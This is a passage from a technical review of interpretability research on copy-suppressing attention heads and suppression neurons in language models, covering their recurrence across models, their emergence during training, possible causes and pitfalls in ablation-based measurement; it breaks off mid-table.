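For a harder one, Wang used the groups from Pythia-410M on prompts with four examples of antonyms or of countries and their capitals. The table gives the change in the right answer's logit after zero ablation of the cancellers:

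| Cancellers identified on | Antonyms | Capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical rules (6 heads) | −1.56 | +0.14 or +0.23 |
| Modular rules (3 heads) | +0.03 | +0.14 or +0.23 |

(Wang gives the two figures for capitals without saying in the text which belongs to which group.)

The six hierarchical cancellers therefore support the right antonym. The three modular cancellers are among them, but removing only those three has almost no effect on antonyms. So the large drop must depend on at least one of the other three, L10H8, L13H1 and L19H15. L11H4 belongs to both groups, and removing it alone lowers the right antonym's logit by only 0.07.

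These measurements use a single logit, and the ablation may also have lowered the logits of other words. Comparing the right antonym's logit with those of plausible wrong answers would show whether the group helps the model choose the right antonym.

The study has one author, and its largest model has only 1.4 billion parameters. It also didn't use the standard method for finding function-vector heads, which ranks heads by how well their average outputs restore the right answer on prompts with scrambled example labels. Until someone compares the heads that the two methods select, the result applies to heads that affect the answers on these rule tasks and may not extend to function-vector heads in general.

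## Recurrence across training runs, model families and sizes

Many of the findings so far come from one training run of one model. L10H7, for instance, is a head in the GPT-2 Small that OpenAI released in 2019. Training the same architecture again from different random initial weights would produce a different network, which might not contain a head that suppresses copies.

### What it means for a component to recur

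A head or neuron's number is only a label. Swapping all the weights of heads 7 and 8 in a layer would leave the model's output unchanged. A new training run could therefore produce a copy-suppressing head under any number, so researchers have to match components across runs by what they do.

In the strictest kind of recurrence, neurons match one-to-one, so a neuron in one model fires on the same tokens as a neuron in another. A looser kind requires only similar components at a similar depth, such as neurons in the last layers that each suppress a small group of tokens. Two models can meet this looser standard without any matching neurons, for example if one has neurons that suppress years and parentheses and the other has neurons that suppress pronouns and digits.

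The weakest kind of recurrence is a shared effect on the output. Two models may both make a repeated name unlikely, but one may do it by lowering the name's logit and the other by keeping later heads from attending to the name.

Gurnee and colleagues similarly distinguish between models that share input-output behavior, algorithms, represented information or individual components, and add that each kind of sharing is usually a matter of degree. Whether a match is found also depends on what differs between the models. Changing only the random starting weights is about the smallest change possible. Two model families differ in training data, architecture and vocabulary, so a failure to find a match between them is hard to attribute to any one of these differences.

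### Few neurons have a counterpart in another run

To look for one-to-one matches, Gurnee and colleagues recorded neuron activations on 100 million tokens and correlated every neuron of one model with every neuron of four others trained from different starting weights. They then subtracted a baseline, for which they replaced the neurons of each layer in the other models with random mixtures of those neurons:

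excess correlation = average over the other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

The mixtures carry much the same information as the neurons but have no special directions, so if two runs shared information without sharing neurons, the two correlations would be about equal. The researchers called a neuron "universal" if its excess correlation, the best correlation minus the baseline, was above 0.5. A neuron with a best correlation of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.2 would qualify.

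In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. A neuron with a good match in one run usually had one in the others too, and the matches tended to be at a similar depth.

The researchers suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, though they leave the question open. Size alone cannot explain their figures, because the share is three times as high in GPT-2 Small as in Pythia-160M, and both models have 12 layers of 3,072 neurons.

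Universal neurons, which have counterparts in other training runs, include some suppression neurons. In the later layers, almost all universal neurons raise or lower a recognizable set of tokens, which makes them prediction, suppression or partition neurons. But many suppression neurons may have no counterpart in another run, and Gurnee and colleagues don't report what share of them do.

Matching neurons one by one may also understate how much recurs. According to the ensemble hypothesis, several neurons share the job of estimating whether, say, a year comes next. Suppose one run has a single neuron that carries a signal s. Another run has four neurons that each carry s plus independent noise with three times the variance of s. The correlations with the first run's neuron are

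with one of the four: 1/√(1 + 3) = 0.50

with their average: 1/√(1 + 3/4) = 0.76

With a baseline of 0.2, no single neuron would pass the threshold, but the average would. A fairer test of the ensemble hypothesis would match groups of neurons that suppress the same tokens.

### When matching neurons appear during training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied the same kind of test to five runs of GPT-2 Small at three points in training. The table gives the percentage of neurons that passed at different thresholds:

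| Training steps | Threshold of 0.6 | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.00% | 4.74% | 9.58% |
| 200,000 | 2.35% | 5.56% | 10.99% |
| 300,000 | 2.41% | 5.71% | 11.33% |

These figures are not directly comparable with the 4.16% above. Nandan and colleagues compared the reference model with one other run at a time and averaged the four resulting shares, whereas Gurnee and colleagues averaged the excess correlation across runs before calculating a share. Nandan and colleagues also used only 5 million tokens.

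The researchers conclude that universal neurons emerge early and then increase steadily, but most of the emergence happened before their first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training. At that checkpoint, the share of neurons that counted as universal at the 0.5 threshold was already 83% of its value at 300,000 steps.

More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers, while layers 3 to 5 were less stable. Suppression neurons are most common at the end of the model, so this suggests that those with counterparts persist once they have formed, but the study doesn't separate them from other neurons.

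Nandan and colleagues also zeroed the universal neurons, which changed the model's predictions substantially. They describe their control as zeroing all the other neurons, about 94% of the total, and report that this changed very little. That would be very surprising in a working language model, so the control group may have been much smaller than they describe. Zeroing universal neurons had its largest effect in the first layer, so the experiment is not evidence that suppression neurons in late layers matter.

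### The depth pattern recurs more widely

The evidence for the looser kind of recurrence is much stronger. All five runs of GPT-2 Medium show the same shift from prediction neurons to suppression neurons at the end of the model.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. This might have produced the pattern, because a neuron that erases the current token from the residual stream would also appear to suppress that token as a prediction. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which have separate matrices, and got largely the same result.

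Lad and colleagues extended the count to 11 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, drawn from the GPT-2 and Pythia families and Microsoft's Phi family of small models. Prediction neurons peak at about 85% of the model's depth. In all 11 models, suppression neurons are most common in the final layers, where they outnumber prediction neurons.

The proportion of prediction and suppression neurons varies greatly between model families. In the Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons, although Phi-1 has fewer prediction neurons than the others. These proportions are 5 to 8 times those in GPT-2 and 3 to 7 times those in Pythia, so suppression neurons would make up only about 3% to 5% of a layer in GPT-2.

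The difference could come from the neurons or from the unembedding, because a neuron's skew and kurtosis depend on both w_out and W_U. If a few tokens have unusually long unembedding vectors, even neurons with random output weights will affect those tokens far more than others and have high kurtosis. Applying the classification to random output vectors in each model would show how much of the gap remains without the trained output weights.

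The last layers also affect the output differently in Pythia and GPT-2 models, even though their neurons look alike. When Lad and colleagues swapped the last two layers, the Pythia models' predictions became almost useless, with very high entropy, while GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. Entropy also rises over the final layers of some unmodified Pythia models, so a high share of suppression neurons there does not necessarily make the prediction sharper.

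The pattern also appears in newer models. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* gives the shares of prediction and suppression neurons by layer in standard and looped models, and the shares are broadly similar in both. The "retrofitted" looped models are not independent cases, because they started from the trained weights of ordinary Llama, OLMo and TinyLlama models and may have kept the neurons they already had. Ouro's developers trained it from scratch as a looped model, so it is better evidence that the neurons form again under a different design.

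The Llama-based models have gated neurons, so the skew of a neuron's output weights does not reliably show whether it mostly promotes or suppresses tokens. Gerstner and Schütze found a late shift toward depletion in 12 gated models, which also supports a recurring late stage. However, depletion concerns the direction a neuron reads, which need not correspond to a group of output tokens.

Entropy neurons also recur, but those in Pythia and Gemma rely less on the final normalization. Gurnee and colleagues found a pair of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small that raise and lower entropy even more strongly than the pair in GPT-2 Medium.

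### Suppressing heads in other models

There is no similar survey of attention heads by depth. The scores McDougall and colleagues calculated for several model families show that heads in models other than GPT-2 Small also suppress the correct token. But they don't show whether these heads, like L10H7, attend to a word because the model is about to predict it.

Dahiya and Blondin compared three fully trained Pythia models on the indirect-object task. In each model, they replaced every head's output in turn with its average over prompts that used the same sentence template, then picked the head whose replacement most reduced the model's preference for the right name. This head was L8H9 in the 160M model, L12H12 in the 410M model and L11H0 in the 1B model.

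All three heads attend from the last position to the second mention of the repeated name ("John" in the earlier example), and their output points away from that name's unembedding vector. Their relative depths differ. Counting layers from one, they are in layer 9 of 12, layer 13 of 24 and layer 12 of 16. The two negative name movers in GPT-2 Small are in layers 11 and 12 of 12.

The Pythia heads also differ from those two GPT-2 heads in that they suppress "John", the wrong answer, whereas the GPT-2 heads mostly suppress "Mary", the right one. The Pythia heads therefore do not work against the task here.

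It is also unclear whether these heads follow the copy-suppression rule, which is to attend to the word that earlier layers predict. The fully trained 160M model predicts "Mary" over "John" by a wide margin, yet L8H9 gives 93% of its attention to "John". This fits the rule only if the model still favors "John" just before layer 8. Otherwise, the head is more likely responding to "John" occurring twice. A logit-lens reading just before layer 8 would help settle this. So would replacing the output of earlier heads that promote "John" and checking whether L8H9 still attends to the name.

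Dahiya and Blondin also examined two GPT-2 models that Stanford researchers had trained independently. Both models contain a head that suppresses the repeated name, but it is a different head in each, as one would expect if only the role recurs. They cite Tigges and colleagues (2024), who found that roles can stay stable over training and across model sizes even when different components fill them.

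### How a suppressing head forms in Pythia

Pythia's developers saved 154 checkpoints of each model during training, so Dahiya and Blondin could trace the three heads back through training. They scored each checkpoint by how often "Mary" received a higher logit than "John" and by the average logit difference.

The models' accuracy starts near chance (50%) and falls before it improves, as they come to prefer the repeated name. In the 160M model, it drops to 31.7% at step 2,000 and then rises to nearly 100%. The model's loss on ordinary text keeps falling over the same period, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, so the drop in accuracy is specific to this kind of task.

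The model ranks "John" above the right name, but a user would not see this preference because both names are unlikely. At the lowest point, the repeated name has an average probability of 2.4% and the right name 1.2%, and in almost 99% of prompts the most likely next token is neither.

This dip recurs across training runs. Nine more versions of the 160M model, which differ in random seed, training data order or starting weights, all fall below 50%, with minimums between 14.7% and 36.3%. The researchers tested only these models' behavior and did not look for suppressing heads in them. They also found the dip with new names, two-token names and new sentence templates.

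#### Heads that copy the repeated name

At the lowest point, a set of heads is already promoting the repeated name. The researchers selected heads whose replacement helped the model on one group of prompts, then tested replacing the whole set on other prompts. They replaced each head's output with its average output on prompts in which no name occurs twice. This raised the logit difference by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model.

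To check that these heads copy a name, the researchers replaced only the value vectors that the heads read at the first mention of "John" with those from a prompt that had another name there. In the 160M model, this lowered the logit of "John" by 2.0 and raised that of the other name by 2.3, so the heads promote whichever name they read.

The choice of heads also mattered in the 160M model, where the selected set improved the logit difference by 1.09 in a separate test, while 200 sets of similar heads from the same layers improved it by at most 0.06. In another 160M model, which the researchers trained with more frequent checkpoints, the selected set improved it by 0.319 and the best comparison set by 0.316, so the evidence for a distinct group of copying heads is much weaker in that run.

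Another possible cause of the dip is that the model detects the repetition and gives the repeated name an extra boost. Let z₁₁ be the name's logit when it appears in both places, z₁₀ and z₀₁ its logits when it appears in only one, and z₀₀ its logit when it appears in neither. An extra boost would make the following quantity positive:

I = z₁₁ − z₁₀ − z₀₁ + z₀₀

If one mention raised the logit by 2 and two mentions raised it by 5, *I* would be 5 − 2 × 2 = 1. The measured values of *I* were negative in every model, between −0.34 and −1.25, so two mentions have less than twice the effect of one. The early preference for "John" can therefore be explained without a special response to repetition.

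#### The head that lowers it

At the same point in training, the future suppressing head is almost inactive. L8H9 in the 160M model gives the second "John" only 0.0088 of its attention. A thousand steps later it gives 0.849, and at the end of training 0.934. The change in the three models was:

| | 160M (L8H9) | 410M (L12H12) | 1B (L11H0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the lowest point | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
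| Logit difference, lowest point → end | −0.75 → 3.79 | −0.70 → 3.09 | −0.54 → 3.23 |
| Head's attention to the second mention | 0.009 → 0.934 | 0.062 → 0.336 | 0.014 → 0.527 |
| Head's output along the repeated name's direction | −0.03 → −6.22 | −0.005 → −2.10 | −0.03 → −7.27 |
| Early logit difference with the finished head | +0.85 | +1.88 | +0.98 |
| Share of the total gain from that transplant | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |
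| Share of the gain lost if the finished model loses the head (calculated) | 59% | 46% | 42% |

The growth is not always steady. The 410M head gave the second mention 0.722 of its attention at step 3,000, more than twice the final value, but its output suppressed the name much more strongly at the end of training. Measurements for the 1B model cover only the lowest point and the end.

Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the finished head by copying its query, key, value and output weights into the same head of the early model. They changed nothing else, so the head's input still came from the early model's other components. Accuracy rose to 68.7%, 89.3% and 81.0%. The early models therefore already contain enough information for a mature suppressing head to find the repeated name, and the missing part is largely the head itself.

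The 35% to 68% does not measure the head's share of the gain during training, because other components normally change alongside the head, whereas the transplant puts a fully trained head into a model at an early stage of training. The last row of the table gives another estimate, based on how much the logit difference fell when the researchers replaced the head's output in the finished model with its average. This estimate is probably biased upward, because they chose each head for the size of that drop. By both estimates, the head still accounts for a large part of the gain in all three models.

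By either method, the head is not the only cause, since the finished models still choose the right name 78%, 90% and 99% of the time without it. A separate search found 14 heads that help by suppressing the repeated name in the released 160M model and 15 in the other 160M model. The order in which these effects appear is clearest in the model with frequent checkpoints. Its copying heads first do measurable harm at step 1,800, and its suppressing heads become reliably helpful only at step 6,000.

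A head's role can also change within a single training run, so a component's number may not identify the same function throughout training. The copying heads that hurt the released 160M model when its performance was lowest later helped it.

### Larger models, other families and another task

The account of copying followed by suppression rests on these Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters. Dahiya and Blondin looked for signs of the same development elsewhere, mostly with cruder tests. They disturbed the information about the repeated name, either in the prompt or inside the model, and checked whether this helped or hurt. For greater-than, the task of completing a sentence with a later year, they disturbed the information about the start year:

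| Model and task | What the researchers replaced | Early effect on the score | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, names | the second mention in the prompt | +0.46 | −4.08 |
| Pythia-6.9B, names | internal state at the second mention | +0.84 | −4.12 |
| Pythia-12B, names | internal state at the second mention | +0.43 | −3.96 |
| GPT-2, two runs, names | output of the first feed-forward block | +1.12 and +1.47 | −4.08 and −4.61 |
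| OLMo-1B, names | internal state at the second mention | +0.04 | −5.14 |
| Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B, greater-than | internal state at the start year | +0.08, +0.10 and +0.32 | −0.74, −0.67 and −0.73 |

In every row, the information first worsens the model's performance and later improves it, but this reversal doesn't require a suppressing head. A fully trained model needs the information that "John" occurs twice, whether it lowers the logit of "John", promotes "Mary" or keeps later heads from attending to "John", so disturbing that information would do harm in each case. In Pythia-160M, a random vector of the same length had almost the same effect as the state from another prompt, so the test mainly measures what happens when the model loses the original state.

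The two GPT-2 runs are the closest match to the Pythia result, because the researchers also located the suppressing heads. Replacing those heads had almost no effect at step 1,500 but lowered the final logit difference by 1.93 in one run and 1.51 in the other. The order of development was therefore the same, although the details of the recovery differed between the runs.

OLMo's result is the weakest of those on names. Its early logit difference was −0.22, and the replacement improved it by only 0.045 (the interval excludes zero), so most of the early preference for the wrong name remained.

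On the greater-than task, the researchers did not identify a head or neuron that suppresses anything. The 410M model was also already above chance at the early checkpoint, with 55.3% accuracy, so it had no failure to recover from. The only similarity is that a piece of information changes from harmful to helpful.

Dahiya and Blondin describe a recurring pattern of development but say they do not take it as evidence that all these models and tasks share one circuit.

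### How far each kind of evidence reaches

The range of model sizes covered by the evidence varies greatly by component. The sizes below are for the models in which researchers obtained each listed result. Some of the same studies ran other tests on larger models.

| Component | Models | Sizes | Method | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late suppression neurons | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi | 124M–6.9B | shape of output effects | most common in the final layers of all 11 models | Lad and colleagues |
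| Neurons with a match in other runs | GPT-2, Pythia | 124M–355M | correlated activations | 1–4% of neurons | Gurnee and colleagues |
| Neurons that weaken what they detect | six families with gated neurons | 0.5B–9B | angle between input and output weights | typical of the last layers in all 12 models | Gerstner and Schütze |
| Detectors that subtract their own token | OPT | 125M–66B | activations and output weights | over 80% of detectors in the 66B model | Voita and colleagues |
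| Entropy neurons | GPT-2, Llama 2, Phi, Pythia, Gemma | up to 7B | frozen normalization scale | present in all five, with differing mechanisms | Stolfo and colleagues |
| Copy-suppressing head | GPT-2 Small | 124M | weights and ablation on web text | L10H7 suppresses predicted repeats | McDougall and colleagues |
| Head that lowers the repeated name | Pythia | 160M–1B | mean ablation and transplants | one strong head in each model, formed after copying | Dahiya and Blondin |
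| Cancellers | Pythia | 410M–1.4B | patched direct effects | heads that oppose the label a rule requires | Wang |
| Heads that lower a false answer | Pythia | 6.9B | direct effects on logits | strength depends on the type of answer | Campregher and colleagues |
| Heads that lower a forbidden word | Llama-2-chat | 7B | weights and swapped outputs | most important heads suppress words they attend to | *Forbidden Facts* |
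| Attention that lowers answers already listed | Llama 3, Mistral | 7B–8B | direct effects by attended word | starts around layer 28 of 32 | Yan and Jia |

The most thorough test of any head examined its weights, its attention and its behavior on ordinary text, and was done on the smallest model in the table. In the larger models, researchers have mostly shown that a head suppresses certain words in one kind of prompt. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model is unusually large, but its detectors subtract the token the model has just read, not a token it is about to predict.

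Many newer models also use a different form of attention. In GPT-2 and Pythia, every head computes its own keys and values. With grouped-query attention, several heads share them, which saves memory. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, for instance, have 32 heads in each layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. What head h in group g adds to the last position is

Σ_t α_t^h × W_O^h v_t^g

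Sharing the value vectors v within a group doesn't prevent a head from suppressing copies, because each head still has its own attention weights and output matrix. If two heads in a group attend to "love" and have output matrices of opposite sign, one raises the word's logit and the other lowers it by the same amount.

Yan and Jia's results show that attention suppresses words from the prompt in two models of this type, although the clearest evidence concerns whole layers. Shared values could partly explain why Dotsinski and colleagues found less specialized heads in Llama 3.1 8B, but that model also differs from the older ones in training data, training length and vocabulary. None of these experiments tested whether a head in such a model attends to a word because earlier layers predict it.

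Llama 2 allows a rough comparison across sizes within one family. The comparison is rough because the 70B model uses grouped-query attention, while the 7B and 13B models use ordinary attention. *Forbidden Facts* found that about 35 components were enough to reproduce the full effect in each model. The 70B model has five times as many heads as the 7B model, so a much smaller fraction of its components accounts for the effect. However, the paper scored the heads' weights for suppression only in the 7B model, so the components in the 70B model may make the forbidden answer less likely in some other way.

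The transplant experiment would be harder to interpret in a grouped model, because replacing one head's key and value weights would also change the other heads in its group. Researchers could transplant the whole group, but any improvement might then come from a different head. They could instead replace only the query and output weights, but these might not work with the early model's keys and values.

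## Why training produces suppressing components, and when measurement misleads

Suppressing components form in models with different training data and designs, so training presumably either rewards them or produces them as a side effect. They may correct overconfident copying, average out errors among many imperfect estimates, or remove information the model no longer needs. They may also be a by-product of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. These explanations are compatible, and different components may have different origins.

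### When lowering a likely word pays off

In the "love and war" example, which uses invented logits, the model gives "love" a probability of 57% without the head, and the head lowers its logit by 1.5. This adds 0.91 nats to the training penalty when "love" comes next and subtracts 0.59 when another word does, so the head helps if "love" is right less than about 39% of the time. If "love" is right between 39% and 57% of the time, the model is overconfident about it, but a drop of 1.5 is large enough to raise the average penalty. A drop of 0.5 would help if "love" were right less than 51% of the time, and a drop of 3 only if it were right less than 26% of the time. The best drop brings the word's probability down to its true frequency, so if "love" were right 25% of the time, the ideal drop would be about 1.4.

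The same drop of 1.5 has very different consequences for more and less confident predictions:

| Probability before the drop | Cost if the word is right | Saving if it is wrong | Helps if the word is right less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.33 | 0.17 | 11% of the time |
| 57% | 0.91 | 0.59 | 39% of the time |
| 97% | 0.10 | 1.40 | 93% of the time |

Making a very confident prediction less confident raises the loss slightly when the prediction is right and reduces it a lot when the prediction is wrong. McDougall and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry is one reason training produces negative heads.

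A head can therefore lower the overall loss and still do badly on a particular test. Suppose it acts in 1,000 contexts like the one above, and the copied word is right in 250 of them. The total penalty rises by 227 in those 250 contexts and falls by 443 in the other 750, so the head reduces the average penalty by 0.22. A researcher who tests only the 250 exceptions will see the head raise the penalty every time. The indirect-object task also tests only contexts where the copied word is right.

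The logits are invented, but L10H7 does matter for this proverb. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in their blog post on copy suppression, *All's Fair in Love and Love* (2023), that GPT-2 Small completes the proverb with a second "love" when they ablate the head.

### Correcting overconfident copying

To test whether L10H7 makes the model less confident, McDougall and colleagues subtracted each head's output from the final logits. Most heads lower the entropy of the predictions, but L10H7, L11H10 and L8H10 raise it. They also compared the model's probabilities with how often its predictions were right, on a scale where 0 means perfect calibration and 1 means constant certainty. Most heads increase overconfidence on this measure, but L10H7 reduces it more than any other head.

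According to one sentence in their account, removing L10H7's direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. But if the head reduces overconfidence, removing that effect should make the model more overconfident. Either the sentence or the sign of the measure is presumably reversed, since the entropy result supports the idea that the head lowers confidence.

These measurements cover all predictions, so they don't show that the head specifically corrects overconfidence about copied words. To test this, researchers could collect contexts where earlier layers predict a repeated word and group them by the probability the model gives that word. If the head does correct this overconfidence, the repeated word should come next less often than the model predicts when L10H7 is removed, and the gap should be smaller when the head is present.

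McDougall and colleagues proposed another test, checking whether negative heads form at the same time as copying heads. Dahiya and Blondin followed Pythia models through training and found that copying did harm before suppression developed, which fits this explanation. But the suppressing heads in those models lower the wrong name's score, and it is unclear whether they respond to the model's prediction as L10H7 does.

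A head that suppresses what other heads copy is useful only if the right correction varies with the context, or if other components need the copying heads' full output. If L10H7 always removed 30% of what the copying heads write, training could get the same predictions by making those heads 30% weaker. The correction may vary because heads in the same layer cannot respond to each other's output. If three of them promote "love", the total may be too high even though each contribution is reasonable, and only a later head can respond to the total. This argument doesn't apply to the small list-sorting model in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, whose copying and suppressing heads work in parallel.

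Negative heads could also form to counteract the tendency to repeat the current token in models like GPT-2, which use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. McDougall and colleagues found their strongest negative heads in such models. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia, which has separate matrices, so copy suppression does not require a shared matrix.

L10H7 fails to suppress many function words, but this does not help to choose between these explanations, since each predicts that the head has less to correct for such words. Words like "of" cause few copying errors, and their short unembedding vectors may make predictions less confident and weaken the tendency to repeat the current token.

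### Averaging noisy estimates

Gurnee and colleagues' ensemble hypothesis explains why a model would have several neurons that estimate whether a year comes next, but averaging alone does not explain why some of them lower the scores of year tokens.

Shared errors could explain this. Suppose s is the real evidence for a year and n is an error that affects two detectors equally:

A = s + n

B = 0.5s + n

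2 × (A − B) = s

B is more active when a year is likely, but the best combination subtracts B because this cancels the error in A. A neuron like B would suppress years and still tend to fire just before them, as Gurnee and colleagues observed in suppression neurons. Without B, the model would have to rely on A with its full error.

This example requires detectors with shared errors, but plain averaging works best when the errors are independent. Measuring how the neurons' errors correlate would show which kind of ensemble, if any, the model uses. Opposition alone is not enough evidence of an ensemble, either here or for the writers and cancellers in the rule-learning tasks. Researchers would need to show that the two groups together predict better than the writers alone with their output scaled down.

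### Clearing away information

Neurons in early layers may subtract information that later layers don't need. OPT's token detectors are one example. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 and Pythia, where almost all neurons that fire on a very large share of tokens have nearly opposite input and output weights. Most are in the first quarter of the model. Such a neuron weakens one direction in the residual stream almost all the time. This could remove information or keep that direction from growing too large. The researchers list this among the results they do not fully understand.

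GPT-2 Small predicts very slightly better when the original embedding is removed after its first feed-forward block. The gain may be so small because the leftover embedding does little harm, or because later neurons already remove most of it. To find out, researchers could ablate the neurons that subtract the current token and measure how much more often the model predicts an immediate repetition.

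Clearing is a less natural explanation for L10H7, because the head suppresses words that the model is about to predict. If an unwanted prediction counts as information to be cleared, clearing is the same explanation as correcting a copy.

### A by-product of dropout

Dropout sets random values inside the network to zero during training, so the model cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. A copy-suppressing head could partly offset the effect of dropout on the output. If dropout weakens the copying signal, the head suppresses less, and the final prediction changes less than it otherwise would. Training might therefore favor such heads even if they didn't improve predictions when dropout is turned off.

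Dropout cannot be necessary for copy suppression, because McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. The effect was weaker in those models, but they also have separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so dropout may not be the reason for the difference. A better test would be to compare two models trained identically except for dropout.

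Dropout also seems unlikely to explain duplicate neurons. In the GPT-2 models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, dropout acts on the combined output of a feed-forward block, not on individual neurons. Setting one entry of that output to zero removes every neuron's contribution to that entry, so a duplicate gives little protection.

Experiments on a finished model can only partly explain why a component formed. McDougall and colleagues point out that a head may form for one reason and later reduce the loss mainly in another way. For instance, L10H7 may have begun suppressing related words after it formed.

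Correcting copies is the best-supported of the four explanations for L10H7. The head improves predictions on ordinary text, responds to predicted repeats and lowers the model's confidence. The ensemble hypothesis and clearing are more plausible for neurons, but both lack the ablation tests that would show a benefit.

### Negative scores from a poor baseline

A component can lower a token's raw logit and still make the token more likely. If it lowers "war" by 1 and every other token by 2, the probability of "war" rises. Researchers who look only at the logit of "war" would mistake this component for a suppressor.

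Mistakes of this kind can be frequent. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares the drop in a token's raw logit after removing components with the drop in its margin over other tokens. The two measures often disagree about whether the removal helped or hurt:

| Model | Target token's raw logit | Disagreement, median | Disagreement, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | −77.8 | 39% | 45% |
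| OLMo-2 1B | 5.3 | 30% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 23.6 | 5% | 17% |

In GPT-2 and OLMo-2, removing more components appears at some points to do less damage when measured by the raw logit. This never happens with the margin in any of the three models.

Comparing only two answers has its own weakness. If an intervention lowers a wrong name, the right name gains on it, but a third name may gain even more. Dahiya and Blondin therefore also used

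margin = logit of the right name − larger of (logit of the repeated name, logit of an unrelated name)

Replacing the output of the heads that copy the repeated name clearly improved the ordinary logit difference in all four Pythia models. The stricter margin also rose in all four, but its confidence interval excluded zero in only two.

### Negative scores by chance

GPT-2 Small has 144 heads. Even if none of them had any real effect on a task, a test with a 2.5% chance of wrongly calling a head negative would find three or four negative heads. The lowest score would typically be about 2.6 standard errors below zero. If researchers picked that head and reported its score on the same prompts, the score would look like strong evidence of suppression.

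Testing the chosen heads on new prompts avoids this problem. When Dahiya and Blondin looked for heads that harm performance early in training, their first screen kept 21 of 144 heads in the released 160M model and 17 of 384 in the 410M model. They ranked these heads on a second group of prompts, fixed the selection, and measured its effect on a third group. The average outputs they used as replacements came from still other prompts, which shared no names or sentence templates with the test prompts. Their confidence intervals accounted for the dependence between prompts with the same template.

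Testing on new prompts shows that an effect is real, but not that it is specific to the chosen heads. To show that, researchers also need to remove random heads, preferably ones whose removal does similar damage. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this in its search for backup heads, which take over when other heads are removed. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, it picks the 16 that best match the original set in depth and effect on the output. Removing these sets does not reveal the backup heads, so the backup heads' response depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

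### Effects through later layers

Direct logit attribution can also give the wrong size or sign for a component's overall effect. When L10H7 lowers a word's score, L11H10 suppresses that word less, so L10H7's direct effect overstates the total reduction. A head could also lower a word's score directly but raise it overall by causing a later head to copy the word.

The method also becomes less reliable further from the output. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) suggest this is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers. They selected neurons and other small units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. When they tested these units in the running model, some had almost no effect on true-or-false answers and others worked against the correct answer. The words a unit's weights promote or suppress therefore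 don't show what the unit contributes to a task.

### What an ablation puts in a component's place

Ablation includes later layers, but its result depends on what replaces the component's output. Ahmad and colleagues place every replacement on a common scale, using pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true. If a is a neuron's activation on the current statement, m the midpoint between its activations on the two statements, and v the replacement value,

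λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

At λ = 1, the neuron is unmodified. At λ = 0, its activation is the same for both statements, and at λ = −1, it has the value from the opposite statement.

Suppose the activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on the false one, so the midpoint is 5:

| Replacement | Value | λ on the true statement | λ on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 or 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 5 | 0 | 0 |
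| Zero | 0 | −5 | 5 |

Mean ablation removes the signal here. Zero ablation instead sends a strong signal for "false" in both cases, which hurts the model on the true statement and may help it on the false one. A researcher who used only false statements could conclude that the neuron normally opposes the right answer.

Mean ablation can fail too. If the activations on another pair of statements are 5.5 and 5.3, replacing the 5.5 with the overall average of 5 gives λ = −4. A replacement outside the range of the two activations causes a larger disturbance when the activations are closer together.

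Replacing a head's output with its output from a different prompt also brings in information from that prompt. On the indirect-object task, this may insert another name, and the model may then improve because the new name competes with the wrong one. Dahiya and Blondin avoided this by averaging the head's output over many prompts with different names.

### Self-repair

Self-repair can make a removed component look less important than it was. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that later layers of DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B compensate for the removal of earlier ones, and called this the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) attributed self-repair partly to the final layer normalization and partly to neurons that normally counteract an earlier head and do so less when it is removed. Ahmad and colleagues report that Rushing and Nanda concluded the process is noisy and unlikely to have a single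 explanation.

Copy suppression produces self-repair automatically, because without a predicted copy there is nothing to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured its share on the indirect-object task by ablating the three name mover heads. If x is a later component's direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation and y its contribution afterwards,

component's share of self-repair = (y − x) / Σ (y − x)

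where the sum covers all later components. With invented numbers, suppose the name movers add 4 to the logit difference. When they are gone, the negative heads' contribution changes from −2 to −1.2 and that of the backup heads from 0.2 to 1.4. The total repair is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2, of which the negative heads supply 40%, and the logit difference falls by only 2. The measured share for L10H7 and L11H10 together was 39%.

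In this example, the negative heads still suppress the correct name after the ablation. An analysis that reports only the +0.8 change could make them seem to support it.

When the name movers predict "Mary", backup heads attend less to the name and so copy it less, while negative heads attend more to it. Removing the name movers makes backup heads attend to the name more and negative heads attend to it less, and both changes help the right answer. Negative heads respond partly to the predicted name's unembedding vector. When the researchers removed this direction from the name movers' output, most backup heads changed little, so those heads must depend on something else.

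*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) gives a similar breakdown for GPT-2 XL. Its copy-suppressing heads normally lower the right answer's lead by 0.41, about 9% of the total. Ablating the ten most important retrieval heads has the following effects:

| Source of repair | Change in the right answer's lead | Share |
|---|---|---|
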